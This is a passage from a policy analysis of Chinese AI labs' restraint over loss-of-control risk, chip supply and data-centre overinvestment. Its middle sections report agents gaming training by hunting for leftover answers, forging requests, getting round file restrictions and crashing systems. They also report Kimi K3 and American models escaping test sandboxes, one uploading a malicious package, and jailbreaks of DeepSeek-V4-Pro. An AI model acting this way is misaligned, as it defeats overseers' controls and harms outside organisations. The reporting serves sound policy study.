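Company leaders have also talked about the danger. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the head of Baichuan, another start-up, compared AGI's potential to cause human extinction to that of nuclear bombs. Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". These remarks suggest that the people running Chinese laboratories were familiar with the idea of losing control of AI two years before the sandbox escapes of 2026.

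Outsiders know much less about what the companies do internally. Concordia AI found so little information about safety practices inside Chinese companies that its review of 2024 examined their pledges and public statements instead. A company may test its models for deception or self-replication without disclosing it, so the lack of a published result is weak evidence that it does not run such tests.

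Regulators see somewhat more than the public. Before a company can register a chatbot, it has to give the internet regulator access to the model, and both provincial and national officials must approve it. But they mainly check the model's answers rather than what an agent might do.

### A safety framework with a stopping point

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest in defining what makes a model dangerous. Its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI, sets two kinds of threshold. A developer whose model crosses a "yellow line" should strengthen safeguards and control how people use it, and one whose model crosses a "red line" should suspend development, deployment or both. No Chinese leader or regulator has publicly set a threshold like this.

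The laboratory also tests models against the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), its report of February 2026, covers several abilities that could contribute to a loss of control:

- **Self-replication.** The researchers added a scenario in which a model has to work with limited resources.
- **Deception and scheming.** They added an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more generally.
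- **Uncontrolled AI research.** They studied "mis-evolution", meaning that an agent changes for the worse as it adds to its own memory and tools without supervision.

They also observed OpenClaw agents interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tried out ways to reduce the risks they found.

These tests measure the risk of losing control much more directly than the question banks that companies use to register chatbots. They also make it harder to claim that nobody in China knows how to start measuring the danger. But the framework restrains only the developers that adopt it. The laboratory can publish a worrying result about another company's model, but it can't order that company to stop training.

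### DeepSeek's untrustworthy agents

DeepSeek has described its own difficulties in more detail than any other Chinese company. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company runs the sandboxes in which it trains and tests agents. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is the last of the paper's many authors.

An agent in training attempts a task, such as repairing a program, inside a sandbox. Software then scores the attempt, for example by checking whether the program now works, and the company adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. DeepSeek trains agents this way, and one unit of its system runs about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. More than 380,000 can be open at once.

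The paper lists "Agent execution is untrustworthy" among seven things the engineers had to design for, along with sudden bursts of demand and interrupted training jobs. The engineers mean that an agent may damage files, use up resources or disrupt other tasks on the same machine. They make no prediction about AI escaping from human control in general, so the warning is narrower than Catherine Thorbecke's Korea Times column suggests when it says the paper "bluntly warns" that agents can be untrustworthy.

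But some of the behaviour they report is quite close to what officials now call loss of control. Agents searched the system's records for leftover answers and tried to forge requests from users. After engineers restricted what agents could read, one looked for a way around the restriction and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. Other agents searched outside the sandbox for existing solutions to copy. In one case, an agent that wasn't cheating crashed the machine's core software with an ordinary search command.

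DeepSeek responded by limiting which files, internal channels and websites its agents could access. Its engineers acknowledge that these controls solve only part of the problem and offer no general protection against destructive behaviour. They say they keep adding defences as the models change.

DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing this work on controlling agents, but it is weak evidence of restraint. An agent that finds the answers instead of solving the problem ruins the training, and an agent that shuts down a file system wastes expensive computing time. DeepSeek would have wanted to prevent both even if nobody in the company worried about losing control of AI.

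The paper also treats misbehaviour as something to contain while training continues. Much of the system exists to keep training going, for instance by saving an agent's work when another job takes over the chips. The engineers say the system has supported DeepSeek's models from V3.2 to V4.1. Better sandboxes make each training run safer and make it practical to train many more agents.

### Chinese work on self-improving AI

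Many researchers worry most about losing control of AI through recursive self-improvement, because each generation of AI would help build a more capable one and people might have little time to check the results. DeepSeek already uses a modest version of this. People could not build enough practice environments by hand, so the company has agents build them for training later agents. Its researchers then check the quality of these environments on an internal platform.

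In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement: Without looking like it*, Zilan Qian argues that Chinese work on AI self-improvement has gone further than foreigners realise. According to Thorbecke's summary, part of Qian's argument is that Chinese researchers describe self-improvement in different terms, so Western readers who search for the usual English phrases can miss it.

Differing definitions of AGI may add to the confusion. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese laboratories think of AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" rather than as a conscious or godlike system. A company with this definition could automate much of its own research and regard the result as a productivity tool.

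Other reports suggest that several companies are openly pursuing self-improving AI. The South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (June 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. SendTech Times' *China's AI Labs Turn Self-Improving Models Into A Chip-Efficiency Test* lists related claims from Alibaba's Qwen team, ByteDance, MiniMax and Xiaomi. It also reports that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI models, said in March that self-evolution was becoming a near-term priority, although she had earlier expected it to take three to five years. SendTech Times is a minor news site, and companies have good reason to exaggerate how much of their research AI can do, so the individual claims need better evidence.

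If Qian is right, it is harder to accept that Chinese companies can wait because they consider runaway self-improvement distant. Some may believe that a dangerous version is far away, but they appear to be working towards it, and TC260 warned in September that AI already showed signs of accelerating its own development. A company that took this warning as a reason for restraint might automate its research more slowly or have people check each step, but the companies' published claims are mostly about more automation.

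Qian opens her essay with a related worry from Dean Ball, an American policy analyst. In December 2025 Ball said that China did not yet seem very focused on AGI, but that if this changed, its late start would make catching up harder and could lead to dangerous outcomes. So if Chinese companies came to believe more strongly in powerful AI, they might decide they had no time for caution instead of becoming more careful.

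### Kimi K3 after its escape

In August 2026 researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a restricted test environment and used the internet to find answers to a cybersecurity test. It did not attack anyone. Reports differ about who ran the test, but it was Frontier Security, an American start-up, working independently with free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, which took no part (Insurance Journal, 2026, carrying Bloomberg's account).

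Frontier and the institute then argued about who was at fault. The institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users have to configure the software themselves (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). Frontier replied that it had used the default settings (衡宇, 2026, *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*). Whoever was at fault, people had left a path to the internet open and the model used it.

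Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said this showed that Kimi K3 lacked the internal guardrails of other models. One test is weak evidence for that comparison. The British institute had found in July that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of tests. Kimi K3 may be worse than its American rivals, but such cheating is common across the industry.

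Moonshot's response is more informative than the escape. The company told a Chinese business newspaper it would not comment, according to 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3"越狱"，跑到GitHub"抄答案"！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026). It did not answer Reuters either. A company that took the finding seriously could have published its own tests, explained why it disagreed with Frontier or promised changes to its next model.

Moonshot's engineers could have been fixing the problem while the company stayed silent. Its lawyers might have advised it to say as little as possible about anything. It was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $50 billion and considering a share listing in Hong Kong. The White House's science adviser had also accused it of training Kimi K3 on banned Nvidia chips and of copying American models through distillation, and Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* notes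 that it had not responded to those allegations.

Chinese regulators did not obviously single Moonshot out. Wang Lihong's warning about sandbox escapes came about three weeks after the report, but it fits the American incidents better, since Kimi K3 did not attack anything. CNA describes her warning and the Kimi K3 case but mentions no investigation of Moonshot or order to change the model. The CAC could have questioned the company privately, as officials often do.

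### The American pauses

The American incidents of that summer were more serious. In the Hugging Face attack, an unreleased OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol reached internal data and login credentials, according to 衡宇. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own security evaluations and found that several of its models had reached the internet because of mistakes in test environments run by outside partners. In one case a model read a real organisation's database and uploaded a malicious software package for others to download. Meta disclosed a similar breach in August.

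OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work afterwards. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

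These decisions fit the definition of restraint well. The companies gave safety as the reason, said what they had stopped, and probably lost training time as a result. But the training pauses lasted only weeks, and they came after models had broken into other organisations' computers. The pauses show that competing companies can stop briefly, but not that they would accept a long delay.

CNA's September account of how China was preparing for AI to escape human control includes no Chinese announcement of a pause over that risk. Its example of Chinese officials delaying AI comes from 2023. The 2026 evidence of a public, clearly explained pause over loss of control is American, though a Chinese laboratory could have paused that year without saying so.

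This alone does not show that American companies care more. Their agents had harmed other organisations, which had good reason to complain and could perhaps sue, whereas Kimi K3 had only looked up answers. OpenAI and Anthropic were also dealing with models that were unreleased or had weaker safeguards for testing, so stopping work could reduce the danger. Moonshot had already released Kimi K3, so pausing could not have contained it. A better comparison would be a Chinese laboratory whose unreleased agents broke into another company's systems.

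DeepSeek's experience comes closest to this. Its agents evaded restrictions and damaged its systems during training, and the engineers describe fixing the sandboxes rather than stopping the training. But the damage they report was to DeepSeek's own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have handled similar trouble the same way for years before harm to an outside victim forced them to do more.

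### What an open release gives up

Releasing a model's weights openly is hard to reconcile with serious worry about losing control of the model, because the developer cannot take the weights back. If OpenAI discovers that a model on its own servers is dangerous, it can switch the model off for everyone. Moonshot can stop offering Kimi K3 on its website, but it cannot delete copies on other people's computers. A corrected version would help only those who chose to install it.

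A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up most of its control over safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* says that an open model cannot have guardrails, which is too strong. But the refusals may be weak to begin with. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that low-skilled attackers could get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100 percent of attempts in every area they tested. They tested misuse by people, but a user who can remove a model's refusals could probably also remove training that makes it obey an order to stop.

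Companies can still have a reasonable case for publishing a model's weights if the model is not yet very dangerous. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. Moonshot had set its release date before the assessment was published, so the finding probably did not influence its decision, but it gave the company no reason to wait.

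Open models can help defenders too. After the July attack, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on leading American models hindered the work. A company that publishes weights may sincerely believe that doing so makes the world safer, at least with today's models.

That argument gets weaker as the models improve. In Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the British institute's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's frontier cyber capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Clark's company competes with open models, but the institute does not. To apply the argument responsibly, a company would need to decide in advance what level of capability would lead it to keep a model's weights private, and test for that level before every release.

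It is not clear that anyone in Beijing could decide for the companies whether to release a model. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* asks whether the government has any way to catch a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos before its maker publishes the weights. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three outcomes it considers plausible for a fictional model called GLM 6. Z.ai might release it like any other model, or offer it to selected companies first and to consumers later. Or the model might stay inside laboratories and ministries, with the public hearing only rumours.

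For now, the companies have strong commercial reasons to keep publishing their models' weights. The Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories earn little from chatbots and text services at home and rely increasingly on foreign demand. Business Standard says Kimi K3's launch reportedly raised Moonshot's daily revenue to several times its earlier level. DeepSeek also intends to keep publishing its weights. If a company kept its best model private for safety reasons, that would be good evidence of concern, because it would give up some of the attention that open releases attract and could lose a lot of revenue.

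But a Chinese company might keep a model closed for reasons other than concern about losing control of AI. Officials might want to keep the technology in China, or the company might want to charge more for the model. In either case, the company could continue training and using the model internally as fast as before.

### When companies did hold products back

Regulation caused the clearest delay in the industry's recent history. According to CNA, Chinese companies put off launching chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and they released several major products after the rules took effect that August. The rules were mostly about content, and companies could keep training in the meantime, but the episode shows that companies will hold back a valuable product when they expect the regulator to object.

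The next table lists the most relevant action by each of the eight developers and what seems to have caused it.

| Developer | Action | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Restricted what agents can reach during training | Cheating and damage that spoiled its training |
| Alibaba | Closed agent features in Qwen, July 2026 | State rules on AI companions |
| ByteDance | Closed agent features in Doubao, July 2026 | State rules on AI companions |
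| Tencent | Withdrew humanlike agents, June 2026 | State rules on AI companions |
| Z.ai | Promised in 2024 not to develop or deploy models with intolerable risks | Unclear; possibly its reputation abroad |
| MiniMax | Signed the December 2024 pledge | An industry initiative with links to the government |
| Moonshot | Declined to comment on the Kimi K3 test | Unclear; possibly legal or commercial caution |
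| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Published danger thresholds and test results | Its own researchers' concern, with state backing |

The companies gave something up where the state acted most directly, but the hazard in those cases was not loss of control. In cases closer to loss of control, such as those at DeepSeek and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the initiative seems to have come mainly from engineers and scientists. Official concern may have encouraged them, but DeepSeek had enough reason of its own to stop its agents from cheating, and the scientists had begun to worry before the Party's leaders spoke about the danger.

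DeepSeek could become an exception. The Asia Society describes it as partly state-owned, without a conventional business model, and valued partly on the expectation of state support. Such a company could postpone a model more easily than Moonshot, which has to impress investors. But the state supports DeepSeek as a national champion, so officials may be reluctant to tell it to wait while its American competitors carry on.

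## Warnings against overinvestment in AI

In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province in China needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was worried about waste, though the question can sound like his warnings about keeping AI under human control. If officials act on his concern, some AI projects will shrink or disappear. But cancelling a data centre because nobody would use it does not count as restraint, and it might even help the strongest laboratories.

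### Xi's question to the provinces

Xi was speaking at a conference on cities, held in Beijing on 14 and 15 July and officially summarised in Xinhua's *Xi addresses Central Urban Work Conference, listing priorities for urban development* (2025). Two days later, People's Daily quoted him on its front page complaining that new projects were "always the same few things" and asking, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" Bloomberg's account, in Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025), calls this unusually blunt, since state media normally print his more formal remarks.

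The economic background explains most of Xi's warning. Prices were falling, and nominal growth, which includes price changes, was 3.9 percent in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest outside the pandemic since quarterly records began in 1993. Electric vehicle makers were using less than half of their production capacity, and the day after the conference, the State Council promised to rein in "irrational competition" among them. Xi's list also suggests that he was worried about overinvestment, because it included electric vehicles, which officials did not fear losing control of. He had given local governments a similar warning about "industry bubbles" in March 2024.

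The Party's theoretical journal later printed a formal version of the speech (Qiushi, 2026). In it, Xi tells cities to build on their own resources and avoid "homogeneous competition", but he also calls innovation the primary driving force of urban development and asks for more work on emerging industries. He wanted cities to specialize, which is compatible with a larger AI industry overall.

### The campaign against "involution"

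Chinese officials call this kind of competition involution (内卷). Companies and local governments put more and more money into competing for the same market, and prices fall until hardly anyone makes a profit. On 1 August 2025 the NDRC promised to intensify its campaign against involution and rein in wasteful investment. According to Caixin's *China Acts to Stamp Out ‘Involution’ and Unfair Competition* (2025), the NDRC would set a single standard for what local governments should and should not do to attract business.

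Four weeks later, the NDRC applied the same message to AI. According to Fortune (2025), Zhang Kailin, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, told reporters that the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach". He wanted provinces to specialise according to their strengths. He spoke three days after the State Council told the whole country how to carry out AI Plus, so he was trying to head off the rush that such an instruction tends to cause.

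At the same briefing, the NDRC said it would keep issuing vouchers to help companies pay for computing power, according to the South China Morning Post. SESEC's account of the briefing includes three economic problems, none of them a danger from AI itself: weak household spending, fiercer competition between companies and lower returns on investment.

### Why local governments build too much

Local governments compete for growth, much of which comes from investment. When Beijing names a favoured industry, city leaders can please their superiors and attract companies by offering land and subsidies for it. Each project may look sensible to the city that approves it, but hundreds of cities are making the same calculation. In energy storage, for example, 26 provinces published 2025 targets that together came to more than double the national one.

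Surplus capacity should eventually drive the weakest companies out of business, but local officials often protect companies in their own area. In July 2025 Qiushi criticised local officials for illicit subsidies, "blind" investment and barriers against companies from elsewhere. The losses then fall partly on local governments, which were already deep in debt. Official figures put their hidden debt, meaning borrowing kept off their official books, at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023. It had fallen to 6.5 trillion two years later, but Beijing had been replacing hidden debt with official bonds, so local governments probably still owed much of the money.

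At this point the central government usually tries to regain control through its power over approvals and funding. Its tools include the NDRC's rules on attracting business and the threat in the October 2026 guidelines to hold officials accountable for blind investment.

### The data centres of 2023 and 2024

After ChatGPT came out, local governments, state-backed companies and property investors rushed to build AI data centres. According to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, which cites MIT Technology Review, more than 500 projects were launched in 2023 and 2024, and more than 150 of them were operating by the time of the report. Up to 80 percent of the new computing resources were reportedly unused.

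The 80 percent figure is shaky. Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review relayed it from Chinese news outlets in March 2025, according to AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), and "up to" makes it an upper limit. But the contractors, project managers and server company executive Chen spoke to described the same slump.

Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* links the building boom to the property slump after 2020, which put pressure on local governments to find something else to build. Many of the centres were out of date before they were fully working. Demand was also shifting from training new models to running finished ones (inference), which can require different equipment and locations. The market for renting AI chips collapsed. Problems had been visible earlier, when China was planning to have 50 "intelligent computing centres" by 2025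 and, by one estimate in Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling*, already had 70 under construction. The article also describes operators who lacked the skills to run complex AI work.

At the end of June 2026, customers were using 71.4 percent of the racks (the cabinets that hold servers) in Chinese data centres, according to more recent official data. That looks much better than the earlier figure, but it can't show how much the situation had improved, because it covers data centres of every kind, whereas the 80 percent was about new AI capacity. A rack in use can also be full of servers that do very little.

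The 71.4 percent figure comes from a commentary published on 25 November 2026 in Study Times, a newspaper of the Central Party School. According to the Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026), the commentary said that some local-government-backed companies had bought mid- and low-end chips that could not keep up with the latest large models, even though advanced computing power was still scarce. It blamed the companies for failing to check what customers needed, and argued that markets should decide where resources go.

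### Warnings and building in 2026

A year after Xi's question, small towns were still competing for data centres. Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, planned to spend 100 billion yuan on a computing park on a barren island by 2030. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, had opened the first half of a 5 billion yuan centre that local officials said would train next-generation AI models. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble in which some major cities were losing investment to places like these.

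The central government was also encouraging construction. At a July 2026 briefing, the NDRC cited estimates that China would invest 4 trillion yuan in its computing network between 2026 and 2030, and urged developers to match projects to demand. That month it also began requiring new data centres to be planned together with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026). This could delay poorly sited projects, but it also gives the wind and solar industries a new customer. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Beijing wants data centres to use clean energy that China would otherwise export, and expects this to increase investment in AI.

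Xi's visit to Ulanqab on 16 October combined encouragement with a warning. The city has fewer than 2 million people, but by the end of June it had attracted 89 data centre projects worth more than 500 billion yuan, involving companies such as Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, Lianhe Zaobao reports. Xi urged officials to finish the remaining projects on time, but also said his biggest worry about new industries was disorderly development, in which everyone rushes in together and then scatters (一哄而起，最后一哄而散). He said he also worried about involution and blind competition. The remarks appear in Newtalk's *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on Chinese state media. Xinhua's English account of the trip, *Xi stresses prioritizing ecological conservation, pursuing green development* (2026), omits them, so its foreign readers would have seen only the encouragement.

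The Study Times commentary of 25 November invoked this warning. On the same day, shares in the Chinese chip companies Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Hua Hong fell by between 17 and 25 percent in Hong Kong. The fall does not prove that Beijing had turned against AI spending. The day before, authorities had announced that they were investigating Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, a well-known supporter of the city's technology industry, for suspected violations of discipline and law. The notice did not name any companies. The fund manager KraneShares thought the news had contributed to the fall, along with weakness in AI suppliers across Asia, but saw no sign that Beijing was withdrawing its support for technology. Two weeks before the fall, *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026) had described data center construction in China as speeding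 up.

### What consolidation could do for the leading laboratories

If officials did cut many weak projects, China could spend less on AI and still advance faster at the frontier. A large training run works best on many chips with fast connections between them, so 20,000 chips spread across ten cities are much less useful for training than the same number in one place. If ten cities each planned a centre with 2,000 chips and Beijing replaced them with one centre of 12,000, the country would buy 40 percent fewer chips, but the largest cluster would be six times as big.

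Beijing has considered something similar. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* describes a draft plan to connect scattered data centres into one network by 2028, with state firms such as China Mobile running most of them and Chinese suppliers providing at least 80 percent of the technology. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, expected the network to give companies wider access to powerful computing and help them improve their models faster. The plan was at an early stage, and it was unclear how the network would work alongside the private data centres of companies like Alibaba. It would also add about $295 billion of spending over five years. Investment was still growing in late 2026, so the case in which total spending falls while frontier development speeds up remains hypothetical.

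Closing the weakest centres might also free fewer useful resources than expected. If their chips are too old or too slow for the latest models, moving them to DeepSeek would do little for its next training run. The buildings may be of little use either. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that older data centres were often physically unsuitable for AI servers and expensive to convert, which helps explain how China can have both empty racks and a shortage of AI computing. The main gain would come later, if money and electricity went to a better project instead of another weak one.

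Consolidation could also slow frontier development if officials backed the wrong companies. The Daily Star's *China backseat driving risks sending AI off course*, an opinion column, notes that the state put billions of dollars into favoured chip companies, many of which failed. It warns that too much planning would squeeze the private sector, from which DeepSeek unexpectedly emerged. A glut of data centres can help such newcomers because idle centres have to rent out their chips cheaply, at least for work those chips can handle.

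There is very little direct evidence of either effect. No public account seems to link the campaign against duplicated projects to extra computing power for a leading laboratory or a delay to one of its models. Ulanqab is the nearest example. According to Inner Mongolia Daily, its government credits an "orders first" approach (订单前置), presumably finding customers before building, with attracting many leading companies. This is what one would expect from a more disciplined boom, but the companies also had other reasons to come, including cheap wind power and an average temperature of 4.3°C, which cuts the cost of cooling.

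### Telling worry about waste from worry about AI

Outsiders can look at what reasons officials give, which agency acts and which projects it cuts.

| Clue | Worry about waste | Worry about losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | Empty racks, debt, price wars | Agents that evade limits, deceive testers or resist shutdown |
| Agencies in the lead | NDRC and the finance ministry | CAC, TC260 and possibly the security ministries |
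| Projects cut first | Small, duplicated or half-empty ones | The most capable models, even if demand is strong |

The reasons are the easiest to check, but the wording can mislead. Newtalk's reporter describes the rush that Xi feared as 失控 (out of control), but is referring only to an uncontrolled investment boom.

The two concerns were on separate agendas on 16 October. UDN reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and the head of the NDRC accompanied Xi in Ulanqab, and official photographs did not show Cai Qi, who sits above the CAC. The same day, Li Qiang chaired the State Council meeting that called for stronger assessment of AI risks. But the division of labour is not strict enough to rely on. The NDRC also signed the May 2026 policy on agents, which deals with loss of control, and a single visit is weak evidence of who is responsible for what.

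The choice of projects to cut is probably the most reliable clue to officials' motives, because it is harder to disguise than the reasons they give. Study Times criticised centres that had bought chips too few customers wanted. An official worried about losing control of AI would have little reason to start with those, since half-empty centres with slow chips are among the least likely places for a dangerous model to appear. He would be more concerned about the busiest centres with the best chips.

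## Telling safety-motivated restraint from a shortage of chips

The best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by several months. We would expect a lag like this if Chinese laboratories were holding back for fear of losing control of AI, but also if they could not get enough chips, and there is good evidence that they can't. The lag alone is therefore very weak evidence of caution. Seeing what laboratories do when they suddenly get many more chips would be more informative, but so far that has barely happened.

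### How far behind Chinese models are

Most published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Alibaba's closed Qwen models scored slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, so the comparison does not seem to leave out a much stronger Chinese model.

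Other tests give longer lags. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. The British institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, tested V4-Pro in April on its own set of benchmarks and put it about eight months behind. More recently, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks.

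The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. According to the newsletter Interconnects, CAISI uses a private benchmark and its own way of scoring another, and these choices greatly affect the result. On Epoch AI's index, the gap has stayed between about three and seven months since DeepSeek released R1. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would actually be seven or eight.

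Estimates of how far Chinese models lag disagree too much for anyone to detect a one-month delay for safety tests. They also cover only released models, so a laboratory that trained a dangerous model and kept it private would look further behind than it was.

### How much computing power China has

Analysts often measure computing power in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million, or about an eighth of the world's total:

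| Source of the chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 |
| Remote access to overseas data centres | 1,026,000 |

He is 90 percent confident that the total lies between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, reached almost the same total by estimating what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, although he admits that both estimates could be wrong. Smuggling is especially hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

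American companies have far more computing power. OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and Google has about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

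Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest of them, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output should be equivalent to 23 million H100s. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's recent production is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 chips in 2025, while a US official forecast about 200,000, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025).

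The spending gap looks similar. The NDRC puts spending on China's computing network at 4 trillion yuan over five years, or about $115 billion a year, while Epoch AI describes AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. The comparison is loose because the Chinese figure is a forecast and covers more than AI.

Chinese developers say that chips limit them. DeepSeek's chief executive called the ban on chip shipments his biggest problem, according to a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee. Eric Xu's remarks about American computing power are consistent with this. Companies have a reason to say that chips limit them, since they want Washington to relax its controls and may prefer to blame a foreign government for a disappointing model.

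Their orders are harder to dismiss. By December 2025 Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters sources cited in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. ByteDance alone planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026. Companies that deliberately kept their models small might still want chips to serve customers, but they would have less reason to order so many chips suited to training.

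China as a whole clearly has enough chips for much bigger training runs than the one for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, so a national shortage alone does not explain that run's size. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of its estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and less than a tenth of its rough estimate for GPT-5. A cluster of 10,000 chips could do this in about 17 days if each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, roughly 40 percent of an H100's usual peak in training.

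No single Chinese laboratory has all of the country's chips. Many are in scattered data centres, and companies need others for experiments and for answering users' questions. A firm that is short of chips also has a reason to build smaller models, which need fewer chips to run. The German broadcaster DW says Chinese companies responded to the chip controls by concentrating on "good enough" open models. Caution could also keep training runs small, but these other reasons seem enough to explain them.

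### What each explanation predicts

A laboratory can train a model on no more than the *A* chips it has available for training, and no more than the *W* chips its managers and regulators are willing to allow. The training run therefore uses the smaller number, min(*A*, *W*).

When chips are the limit, *A* is smaller than *W*, and a delivery of suitable chips should make the next run bigger within the few months needed for installation and training. When caution is the limit, *W* is smaller than *A*, and the same delivery should not change the size of the next run. The laboratory might instead leave the new chips idle, test its existing models with them or use them to serve customers.

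Suppose, with invented numbers, that two laboratories are both six months behind the frontier. Each trained its latest model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. The first had only those chips and would have used 60,000 if it could. The second had 60,000, but its managers refuse to train on more than 20,000 until testers can show that the current model obeys an order to shut down.

| | Short of chips | Cautious |
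|---|---|---|
| Chips available for training | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Chips used in the latest run | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Next run after 40,000 training chips arrive | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Next run after 40,000 chips arrive that can only run finished models | 20,000 | 20,000 |

An outsider who knew only the lag and the size of the latest training run could not tell these laboratories apart. If both received more training chips, the difference would show, because the first laboratory's next run would be three times as large. Chips that are good only for inference (running finished models) would not reveal it.

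Real cases would be harder to tell apart, because a company may use new chips to serve customers without having any safety concern. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for running AI models appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips. If the first laboratory gave 30,000 of its new training chips to waiting customers, its next run would grow by only half. Idle chips are good evidence of restraint only if the company could have sold the computing time. They may instead be idle because nobody wants them, as in the half-empty local data centres.

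### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier export controls. It reversed the decision that summer. A sudden loss of chips should be as useful a test as a sudden gain, because it would slow a laboratory that was short of chips but might not affect one that was leaving capacity unused.

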